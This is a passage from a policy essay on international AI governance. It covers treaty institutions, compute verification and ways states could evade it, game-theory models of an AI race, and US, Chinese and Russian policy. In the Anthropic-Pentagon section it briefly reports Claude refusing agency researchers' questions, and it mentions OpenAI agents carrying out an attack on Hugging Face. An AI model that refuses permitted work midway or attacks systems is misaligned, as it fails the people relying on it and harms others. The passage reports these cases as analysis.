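An "IAEA for AI" would check that states keep their promises. OpenAI's leaders suggested something like it in May 2023, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the idea the next month. The IAEA was founded in 1957 both to spread nuclear power and to make sure recipients did not misuse it. It existed for more than a decade before the NPT gave inspectors a clear rule to enforce. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that no such body exists for AI, so a treaty would have to create one. Before states agree on a limit, an agency could measure models and build a staff, as the testing institutes do, but it would have no violations to find.

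A "CERN for AI" would be a laboratory where countries do research together. Twelve European countries founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, because none could easily afford the largest accelerators alone. It does no military work and publishes its results. In the modest version of the AI proposal, states would share computers for safety research, and they could start without China or the United States. In the ambitious version, the laboratory would be the only place in the world allowed to build the most powerful models. This resembles the Baruch Plan and has the same problems. The laboratory would need inspectors to make sure nobody else built such models, and it could not publish everything. Governments would also disagree over where to put it. CERN avoided most of these problems because nobody expects its research to bring a military or commercial advantage.

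Aviation offers a model for certification. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency created by a 1944 convention, writes common safety standards. National regulators certify aircraft and airlines, and other countries accept the certificates if the standards are high enough. ICAO audits the regulators but has no power to ground an aircraft. Countries are under pressure to comply because their airlines may lose the right to fly to the United States or the EU if their oversight is weak.

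In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for civilian AI, in which an international body would certify countries rather than individual models. Members would deny uncertified countries AI products and the supplies needed to make them. The system would not need a world inspectorate, and it would give companies a commercial reason to want strict regulators at home.

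Aviation certification has weaknesses as a template for AI regulation. Regulators can become too close to manufacturers, as the American one did with Boeing before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Because certification controls sales, it would not stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it internally. Aviation law also exempts military aircraft, much as the Council of Europe's convention exempts defence.

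### When did agreements work?

Four conditions recur in the more successful cases. A ban is easier to enforce when the banned item has few suppliers, and it is possible to check when the item is visible. A government gives up less when the item has low military value or acceptable substitutes. The ratings below are rough.

| Subject | Few suppliers | Visible objects | Low military value | Acceptable substitutes |
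|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | No | For some: alliances |
| Chemical weapons | No | Large stockpiles only | Mostly | Yes |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Landmines | No | Partly | Depends on the neighbours | Partly |
| Blinding lasers | Yes, in 1995 | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Yes, for chips | Data centres, but not methods or copied models | No | Partly |
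| Autonomous weapons | No | No | No | Partly |

No agreement needed all four conditions. The NPT has lasted, even though nuclear weapons are extremely valuable, because bomb material is scarce and hard to make. The laser protocol has lasted without any checks because armies hardly wanted the weapons. Biological weapons were also thought to have low military value, but the Soviet Union violated the convention on a huge scale and nobody could prove it for years. Low military value is therefore a weak safeguard when one government thinks the weapons are more useful than others do.

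Frontier AI looks most like the nuclear case. A handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips, and large data centres use as much electricity as a city. These advantages for enforcing a limit are strongest for the biggest training runs and will shrink if other countries learn to make the chips. Demand for AI is far greater than demand for nuclear material ever was, and comes from businesses as well as armies. Existing models and specialised systems would replace some of the capabilities lost under a limit, but they would do little to reassure a government that believed its rival was about to build a system that would give it a decisive advantage.

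Autonomous weapons do badly on all four. Their computers are ordinary commercial products, and a software change can turn a remotely piloted drone into one that picks its own targets. The narrower ban on targeting people does better. Armies that accepted it could still use autonomous weapons against military equipment, and could attack people with remotely piloted drones whenever the radio link holds. Fibre-optic cables, which both sides in Ukraine already use to steer drones past jamming, make remotely piloted drones a better substitute over short distances.

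## Could compliance be verified?

Governments could probably learn to check what large, declared data centres are doing if they spent several years building the equipment. Finding a small hidden cluster would be much harder, and nobody has a reliable way to tell from outside whether a weapon chooses its own targets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that rules on data-centre computing were not yet verifiable but could be after five years of serious effort. They rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons "very limited" in 2025 and only "limited" after the same five years.

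### Why inspectors would count chips

Training a frontier model takes algorithms, data and computer chips. A company can copy algorithms and data onto a drive unnoticed. Chips are easier to track because each one can be in only one place at a time, costs about $30,000, gives off heat and comes from one of very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Electricity is also easy to measure, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) accounts for computing power instead because electricity has so many other uses.

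The number of chips also puts a ceiling on how much training anyone can do:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that chips reach in practice. Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would reach 10²⁴ operations, the cap in the MIRI draft treaty, in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

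| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years | 2 × 10²³ |
| 100 | 289 days | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

With 8-bit numbers and slightly better utilisation, the chips would need only about two-fifths as long, so these times are on the slow side.

How small a cluster inspectors must track depends on the cap and on how long a cluster could stay hidden. Under a cap of 10²⁴ operations, they would have to know about every cluster of 80 chips or more if a cluster could stay hidden for a year, and every cluster of 40 or more if it could stay hidden for two. They would also have to visit known clusters more than once a year, because 1,000 chips could reach the cap in a month and then go back to ordinary work. A cap of 10²⁶ would be far easier to police, because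 reaching it within a year would take about 8,000 chips.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Secrets at risk | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Missing chips and unexplained purchases | Chips sold before it began; smuggled chips | Who owns how much computing power | Feasible for new chips |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Small or disguised sites; what a site is computing | Locations and power use | Available now |
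| Site inspection | Undeclared or altered equipment at a known site | Unknown sites; work done between visits | Layout, equipment, sometimes customers | Available now, but needs many inspectors |
| On-chip features | Which code and model a chip runs | Older chips; chips that someone has hacked or sabotaged | Models and data, if the security fails | Commercial versions exist; stronger ones are years away |
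| Sampled re-computation | False descriptions of declared work | Work that nobody declared | Models, data and training methods | Pilots |
| Network taps | Undeclared data moving through the monitored cables | Data that leaves by another route | The contents of the traffic, if the tap leaks | Pilots |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects, including small ones | Loyal teams and good liars | Whatever the person knows | Available now, with uncertain results |

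Most of these ideas are several years old. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed combining three of them. Chips would save occasional records of the model they were training, inspectors would check those records against the developer's account, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile chips secretly. In 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Akash Wasil and colleagues, sorted the options by how much cooperation they need from the country under suspicion. Later that year, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, surveyed ways to check compliance with three example policies. Research since then has mostly examined how to build the equipment and how a determined government might defeat it.

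### Finding the chips

A chip registry would work like a car registry. The manufacturer would record each chip's serial number, and owners would report where they installed it and when they sold or scrapped it. Inspectors could then visit a random sample of addresses to see whether the chips were there.

AI chips already in circulation would be difficult to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for 1,000 clusters of 1,000 chips each. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI had identified data centres holding just 15 per cent of them, although it was looking only for large data centres.

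Such checks could already help enforce US restrictions on AI chip exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspection of data centres as relatively well established. It also suggests auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies sell to each customer, which would be new. Trying these methods on exports would show which ones work before a treaty depends on them.

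Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, almost all of which leaves the building as heat. The cluster fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers. According to American figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a small building with many towers stands out.

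The cooling equipment of a 1,000-chip cluster looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A 100-chip cluster fits into a 12-metre shipping container with no noticeable cooling outside. Small clusters are also hard to identify from electricity records. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, but millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a 100-chip cluster.

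Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find clusters of about 10,000 chips but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of that size needs three days to reach 10²⁴ operations and about nine months to reach 10²⁶. Satellites could therefore help enforce a cap of 10²⁶ operations but would be of little use in enforcing a cap of 10²⁴.

The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure assumes that owners aren't hiding their chips, and an owner could hide them in a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they thought one at the upper end would be hard to conceal.

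### Checking what known chips are doing

An inspector in a data centre can count chips, read serial numbers and look for extra cables, but can't see what the chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous.

Sampled re-computation can check the developer's account of the work. It relies on hashes, which are short strings calculated from data. If someone changes the data, the hash changes too, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. A check might proceed as follows:

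1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and gives inspectors the hash of each copy.
2. The developer declares which code, data and settings it used.
3. Inspectors choose a few intervals at random, and the developer brings the saved copies and the data for those intervals to a secure facility.
4. The facility checks them against the hashes, repeats the training for those intervals and compares the results with the next saved copy.

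The developer does not know in advance which intervals inspectors will choose. If it falsified a share p of its records and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a developer that had falsified 0.1 per cent of its records. If it had falsified 1 per cent, 300 checks would give about the same chance. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre.

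Two runs of the same program rarely match to the last digit, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors who compare runs must therefore allow small differences, and a cheater may be able to hide something within them.

Re-computation also can't show that the chips did nothing else. To check that, inspectors can use the compute formula to calculate how many operations the chips could have performed, then compare the result with what the developer declared. If 1,000 chips could have performed 10²⁴ operations in 29 days and the developer declared only 6 × 10²³, it must account for the rest. If the chips were idle for part of that time, power meters should show it. Baker and colleagues propose such sensors, but inspectors would need good estimates of how much power each kind of work should use.

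Inspectors would use network taps to look for undeclared work in the data passing through the cables. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device for the links between a data centre and the outside world. It hashes everything that enters or leaves and passes only the hashes to inspectors, who can later demand the original data behind any of them. A developer could try to smuggle results out by hiding them in unused parts of a message or in the timing between messages, so the device also rewrites those parts and evens out the timing.

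A network tap at the edge of the site would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out through the cables, but it would not stop the training. Guards would still have to make sure that nobody carried the model out on a drive, and the developer could still use it inside the building. Taps between the chips could detect the training itself, but those links carry far more data. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic engineering questions that are still unsettled, including whether the light signal stays strong enough after a tap splits it.

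On-chip features could provide the most complete information because the chip would report what it was running. Nvidia's newer chips already offer "confidential computing", which lets a customer run a program on someone else's machine while hiding the data from the machine's owner. The chip can also prove which program it ran. Companies developed this for commercial customers, and Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks it is probably good enough for checks on commercial models. He would not rely on it against the United States or China, because it was not designed to resist an attack by a great power.

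A stronger version would need new chips. China would have to trust a chip designed in America, or vice versa, but inspectors can't examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues estimate that even an acceptable design would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's chips.

Interviews and whistleblowing need no new technology, and they could reveal a project that satellites would miss. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying an American scheme for reporting financial crime, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

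Whistleblowing works best against large projects. Suppose each employee has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a secret project in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is over 99 per cent with 500 employees, but just under 10 per cent with ten. The chances would be lower if a state picked loyal staff and threatened their relatives. Scher also proposes funding research into lie detection, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

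### What inspectors would see

A dishonest inspector could copy a developer's model weights, which are its most valuable secret. Inspections could also expose training methods, customers' conversations and military projects. A government might therefore refuse inspections even if it was complying, and the other side could not tell whether it was hiding a violation or protecting a legitimate secret.

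Inspectors also need to keep some of their tests secret. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains dangerous information, and a developer that sees the test beforehand can train the model to pass.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard together. The developer would bring its data, the inspectors would bring their tests, and only the verdict would leave the building. The two governments would first have to agree on where to put it, which chips to trust and how to make sure that neither had planted a bug. In a June 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a design that doesn't require chips that both sides trust. Each side would repeat the computation on its own machines and compare the answers. But the inspectors' machines would then handle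 the developer's data, so the facility would have to stop them from sending any of it out.

The tap by Cankaya and colleagues protects the developer more simply. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of every signal sent to the inspectors, so the developer can confirm that they receive only hashes. However, the developer must store all the original data for as long as the agreement requires, in case inspectors ask for it.

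Harack and colleagues advise governments to start keeping AI data centres away from advanced military equipment now, so that future inspectors could visit the data centres without seeing the equipment. States could also agree to check computing only after a delay, which would protect military plans that become less sensitive with time. With a training cap, however, a long delay would be dangerous because any forbidden model would already exist by the time of the check.

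Verification equipment also gives power to whoever controls it. A chip that blocks forbidden programs could also block those of a competitor or a dissident. Baker and colleagues recommend that any mechanism for switching chips off require approval from several parties.

### Prototypes, time and money

Companies and researchers are running the first verification pilots. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a re-computation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing operates a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. Lucid's pilot is more useful for judging a treaty, because a rival government would also try to defeat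 the verification.

The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown that several organisations can inspect a program together and then run it on private data without revealing the data to one another. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this method at scale today. The demonstration is better evidence that the method works than that it would withstand an attack, because all three participants wanted it to succeed.

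Harack and colleagues think developers might build and install devices outside the chip after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new on-chip features would take years. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their tap to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively cheap parts. These estimates are for early devices, and Harack and colleagues say the cost and time of installing a tap-based system at scale are still unknown.

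Re-computation would also need many chips. Repeating 1 per cent of a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁴ operations, which would occupy 1,000 chips for 29 days. Inspectors could repeat a smaller share, but would then be less likely to catch a brief violation.

The inspectors' rules would need regular revision too. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, notes that the procedures for chemical weapons have stayed largely the same since 1997, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. It recommends creating a new inspectorate for AI instead of giving the job to the IAEA.

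### Ways around the count

A developer could split a training run across several sites. Ten containers with 100 chips each could reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month if they lost little time exchanging results over the internet. Slow connections usually make split training less efficient today, but researchers are developing methods that need less communication. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed that these methods would succeed, and concluded that inspectors would then have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones. In that case, satellites would no longer be useful, but a registry would, because it covers chips wherever they are.

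Smuggled and older chips are the biggest gap in a registry. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips are outside the system, not on their share of the world's total. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days even if the registry covered 99 per cent of all chips. These chips will matter less as they wear out, but only if their owners don't get new ones. Harack and colleagues add that the best gaming processors are nearly as capable as AI chips, and millions of people own them.

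A training cap does not limit how long a finished model may work on a problem, so inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use. The two produce different traffic between chips, but reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish because much of the computing looks like ordinary use: the model attempts many problems, and the developer then adjusts it towards the attempts that worked. Copies of a finished model can run on a few machines, and Baker and colleagues warn that a power meter's margin of error could hide use on that scale.

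Research may need even fewer chips. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the ideas behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight chips fit into one server, and Scher knows of no method that could find all such servers.

But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need a bigger cluster to test them. That would give inspectors another chance to catch the researchers. Few people can do this work well. According to a note on the If Anyone Builds It website, the head of Amazon's research lab for human-level AI said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing power for a frontier model. Inspectors could keep in touch with a group of that size, but interviews will matter less if AI systems take over the research.

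Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight verification proposals and found that most of the attention goes to facilities inspectors already know about. Less goes to finding unknown facilities, although that is the part of verification most likely to fail as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. A more accurate power meter at a known facility would help little if the forbidden run takes place at one inspectors haven't found.

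### Why weapons are harder to check

Counting chips does not help verify limits on autonomous weapons, because a drone's software can run on one small commercial computer. Baker and colleagues see a similar problem with limits on military AI in general, because armies often need only small-scale AI for a narrow task.

The feature that makes a weapon autonomous may be a few lines of software. A drone might find a vehicle, compare it with a target profile, send a picture to an operator and wait for approval. An engineer could remove the wait for approval, or program the drone to attack if the operator doesn't answer within ten seconds. The camera, engine, warhead and radio would stay the same. An army could send the change to thousands of drones overnight and reverse it before inspectors arrived.

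Inspectors could try to check the software itself. An army might give them the hash of an approved version, which they could compare with the hash of the software on a sample of drones. They would need access to the drones and proof that each computer was reporting its real software. They would also need to keep up with an army that updates its drones every few weeks. Armies would strongly resist inspection, because the software shows what confuses the sensors and so how an enemy could hide from them.

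Hardware gives some clues about whether a drone can attack without human control, such as the missing antennas on the Russian drones in Ukraine. Finding an antenna proves much less, since a drone can carry one and still attack without using it. CSET's *AI Verification* lists bans on autonomous weapons among the rules states would need a way to verify, but a ban on a capability is hard to check if a software update can add it. A rule about records or use would be more practical.

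### Reviews, event logs and rules on deployment

The legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires is the easiest check to build on. States could tell one another how they conduct reviews, which conditions they attach to a type of weapon, and which software changes trigger a new review. This would expose a government that had no review procedure, but it would not show whether the weapon in the field matched the one its lawyers had examined. Governments could publish a summary without revealing much, but they could also easily make it misleading.

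An event log would record what happened in each attack, like the flight recorder in an aircraft. It would need to include the software version, the target profile, when the system detected the target, and who, if anyone, gave approval and when. Many drones explode on impact, so the control station would have to keep the log. But a drone that loses its radio link couldn't report its last decisions, which are the ones investigators would most want to see.

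Armies could also alter their logs. To make that harder, they could send a hash of each day's log to a neutral body, which would learn nothing about the attacks from it. If investigators later asked for the log of one strike, they could check whether anyone had changed it, but they would need other evidence, such as a crater or a video, to find a strike the army had left out. Logs would be particularly useful for detecting rubber-stamping. If an operator had approved 40 targets in two minutes, the timestamps would show it, whatever the army said about its procedures.

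Outside observers have the best chance of verifying rules on deployment, because these rules can be based on facts that can be established from satellite images, news reports and wreckage. States could agree, for instance, not to use autonomous weapons in towns, or to use them only at sea. Investigators can usually establish where and roughly when a strike took place. But they would still have to prove that the weapon had chosen its own target, so an army could answer every accusation by claiming that an operator had approved the attack.

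Negotiators could remove that excuse by applying the rule to every weapon of a given type, whatever mode it was in. START similarly assigned an agreed number of warheads to each type of missile. Once a state had tested a loitering munition in autonomous mode, every munition of that type would count as autonomous, and using one in a town would break the rule. Wreckage would then be enough to prove a violation. But armies would also lose lawful uses of the same munition under human control, and they would have a strong reason to hide their tests.

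## How does national security competition block or shape agreement?

Two governments can fear the same danger and still refuse to limit AI, because each expects that holding back alone would help its rival. A simple two-state game helps show when this expectation prevents an agreement and what might change the result.

### A game with two states

Suppose states A and B can each either race to build a more powerful AI system or hold back. The payoffs here are invented for illustration. If both hold back, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 4, since neither gains a lead and both spend resources on the contest. Each state that races also imposes an expected harm h on both states, through accidents, misuse or a crisis.

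| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A: 5, B: 5 | A: −h, B: 8 − h |
| A races | A: 8 − h, B: −h | A: 4 − 2h, B: 4 − 2h |

If B restrains, A does better by racing when h is below 3 (8 − h > 5). If B races, A does better by racing when h is below 4 (4 − 2h > −h).

When h is below 3, the states therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if they had both shown restraint. When h is above 4, each state shows restraint whatever the other does. When h is between 3 and 4, each shows restraint only if it thinks the probability that the other will do the same is above 4 − h. That probability must exceed 50 per cent at h = 3.5 and 90 per cent at h = 3.1.

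Inspections can make restraint the better choice even when h is below 3. Suppose inspectors detect cheating with probability q, and the cheater then faces a penalty F, such as sanctions. Cheating on a restrained rival is worth 8 − h − qF, so restraint holds if qF exceeds 3 − h. At h = 1, a penalty of 4 is enough if inspectors catch more than half of all cheating. If they catch only one case in twenty, the penalty must exceed 40, five times the prize for racing alone.

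### How large is the danger, and how large is the prize?

Trump told reporters after the Shenzhen meeting that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd. A leader who believes this sees a bigger prize for racing alone. If the prize were 12 instead of 8, a state with a restrained rival would race as long as h was below 7. With h between 4 and 7, each state would race only if the other held back, so each would try to look too committed to stop.

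*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the scale of the military advantage AI could bring is itself a reason for restraint. A system that could defeat every other army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of, and a rival might go to war to stop it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could take over their own country. In the paper's example, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets only 2. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

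National security competition explains why a government might race to build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, they will build it. But if an agreement with inspections cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent, it would be safer for them not to build, even if they still saw the same risk of losing control.

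Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the same choice in more detail. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the states are level and the winner takes everything, their formulas imply that both race when the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Both pause when it is more than about 8.9 times that value, and between these thresholds the result depends on trust. If the winner's advantage is 30 per cent smaller, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8.

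Anyone who counts human extinction as a possible outcome will put the loss far above these thresholds. But the model defines pausing favourably, because a state that pauses keeps developing safely and can still win. The leader would lose more under a treaty that stopped everyone. The preprint also argues that governments increasingly recognise the danger, but its evidence is mainly from 2023 and 2024, before the change of administration in Washington. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

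RAND researchers have used both approaches. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, names the pessimistic model in its title. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. These models can show which beliefs would make a race rational, but not whether those beliefs are correct.

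### How far ahead is anyone, and would cheating show?

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks, according to VOA. Trump said in September that the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", CBS News reported, while the researchers who propose treaties estimate six or seven months.

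Trump treats the lead as a reason not to cooperate. The model by Roussel and colleagues suggests that a lead is a reason to cooperate if the agreement preserves the gap. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, it has no reason to race against a rival that has paused. The state behind would still be tempted to cheat unless the loss from a catastrophe were more than about 3.6 times the value of a safe win. A leader with a secure advantage can therefore hold back, but it needs good inspections. The state behind also needs a reason to accept its position, such as access to chips or to the benefits of existing models.

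How easily cheating can be detected depends on what the agreement limits. A moderate fine might deter a government from secretly building a data centre big enough for satellites to find. A software update that makes drones autonomous is so unlikely to be detected that even very heavy sanctions might not deter it. This helps to explain why military powers resist a ban on autonomous weapons even when they say they want people to stay in control.

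### American policy: stay ahead and deny chips

The Trump administration rejects central control of AI by international bodies, as White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025. A year later, after Xi's visit to Washington, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. He has since said he is open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

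Bessent defends keeping the American lead in AI on security grounds. According to Frudd, he told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that American laboratories at the frontier provide the best protection. But OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, which contradicts his claim about Chinese models.

This policy relies mainly on export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the best chip China can buy under licence, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China tries to develop its own, The Straits Times reported.

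Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, citing Nikkei Asia). On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to limit such access.

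*Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (Katten, 2026) explains that the rule requires suppliers to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another restricted country. This measure multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. The limit is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A cluster of that size could reach 10²⁴ operations, the cap in the MIRI draft, in about 38 days, but would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The rule therefore leaves room for small training runs. Data centres count together only if they are linked, so a company might still rent just under the limit at each of several unlinked ones.

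Most chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because the department sees a high risk that someone will divert them to China. Congress may go further. Four days before the rule, three Republican committee chairmen asked for four chip-control bills to be included in the annual defence legislation, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*.

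Export controls affect the chances of an agreement partly by slowing China down, which makes an American lead more secure. They also create records that a treaty would need. Under the November rule, if a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. American companies in the five countries don't need a licence but must report every month. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese limits, although Trump has shown no interest in such a trade.

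But the export controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, the few suppliers that now dominate the market will lose that position, and a compute cap will be harder to enforce. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind". The controls also weaken the threat of punishment for cheating, since a country that already can't buy the best chips has less to lose by breaking an agreement.

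On 30 September, four days after Xi left Washington, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. A four-star officer will lead it, and it will have powers similar to those of a military service, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The department will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, and create new career paths for the troops who operate them. The command is still about a year away, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Once it exists, any proposal to limit autonomous weapons will face opposition from a large organisation with a budget and careers to protect.

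### Chinese and Russian policy

China has officially called for both international rules on AI and AI-enabled armed forces. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported discussions at the UN on an international institution for AI and opposed "technological monopolies" and unilateral coercive measures, a clear reference to American export controls. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it urged major countries not to seek absolute military advantage. But in his report to the Communist Party congress in October 2022, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

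A government can sincerely ask for rules while it races, because in a prisoner's dilemma each state prefers joint restraint to a joint race. Asking for rules is therefore weak evidence that a government would keep them. China would give better evidence by declaring its large data centres or letting foreign inspectors into one. Because China is behind in frontier models, it also gains from rules that slow the leader down, and it risks little by calling for them in a forum the United States rejects.

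Russia has more reason to oppose limits on autonomous weapons than limits on frontier AI. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and added that nobody should have a monopoly. But Russia has few advanced chips and is not close to leading in frontier models, so a cap on training would restrict it little. Limits on autonomous weapons would affect it more, because it is using increasingly autonomous drones in a war. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva expert group, Russia described how its armed forces develop weapons with AI under existing law, with people remaining responsible. This fits its later opposition to new restrictions.

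### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Competition also affects which limits a government will accept from its own companies. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later asked for assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

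When the talks failed, the government labelled Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. On 3 March 2026 Hegseth barred its products from Pentagon contracts under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each decision in a different court.

Anthropic won in California on 27 August. The judge found that the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, did not cover the company. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

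On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the second decision against Anthropic by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. It concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public statements. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too,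 required malicious intent.

In mid-November the second ban remained in effect and Anthropic had challenged the ruling. The California court's permanent injunction against the first ban was also still in force. Contractors have to remove Claude from their Pentagon work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how to fight within the law. A commander also can't rely on a model that may refuse halfway through an operation. But the department could have bought another company's model without treating Anthropic as a security risk. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. That risk will discourage companies from setting limits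 on military use.

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all "lawful" purposes, and a treaty or statute could change what is lawful. If Congress banned autonomous weapons that target people, the Pentagon could not demand Claude for that use, and Anthropic would not need a contract term to prevent it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

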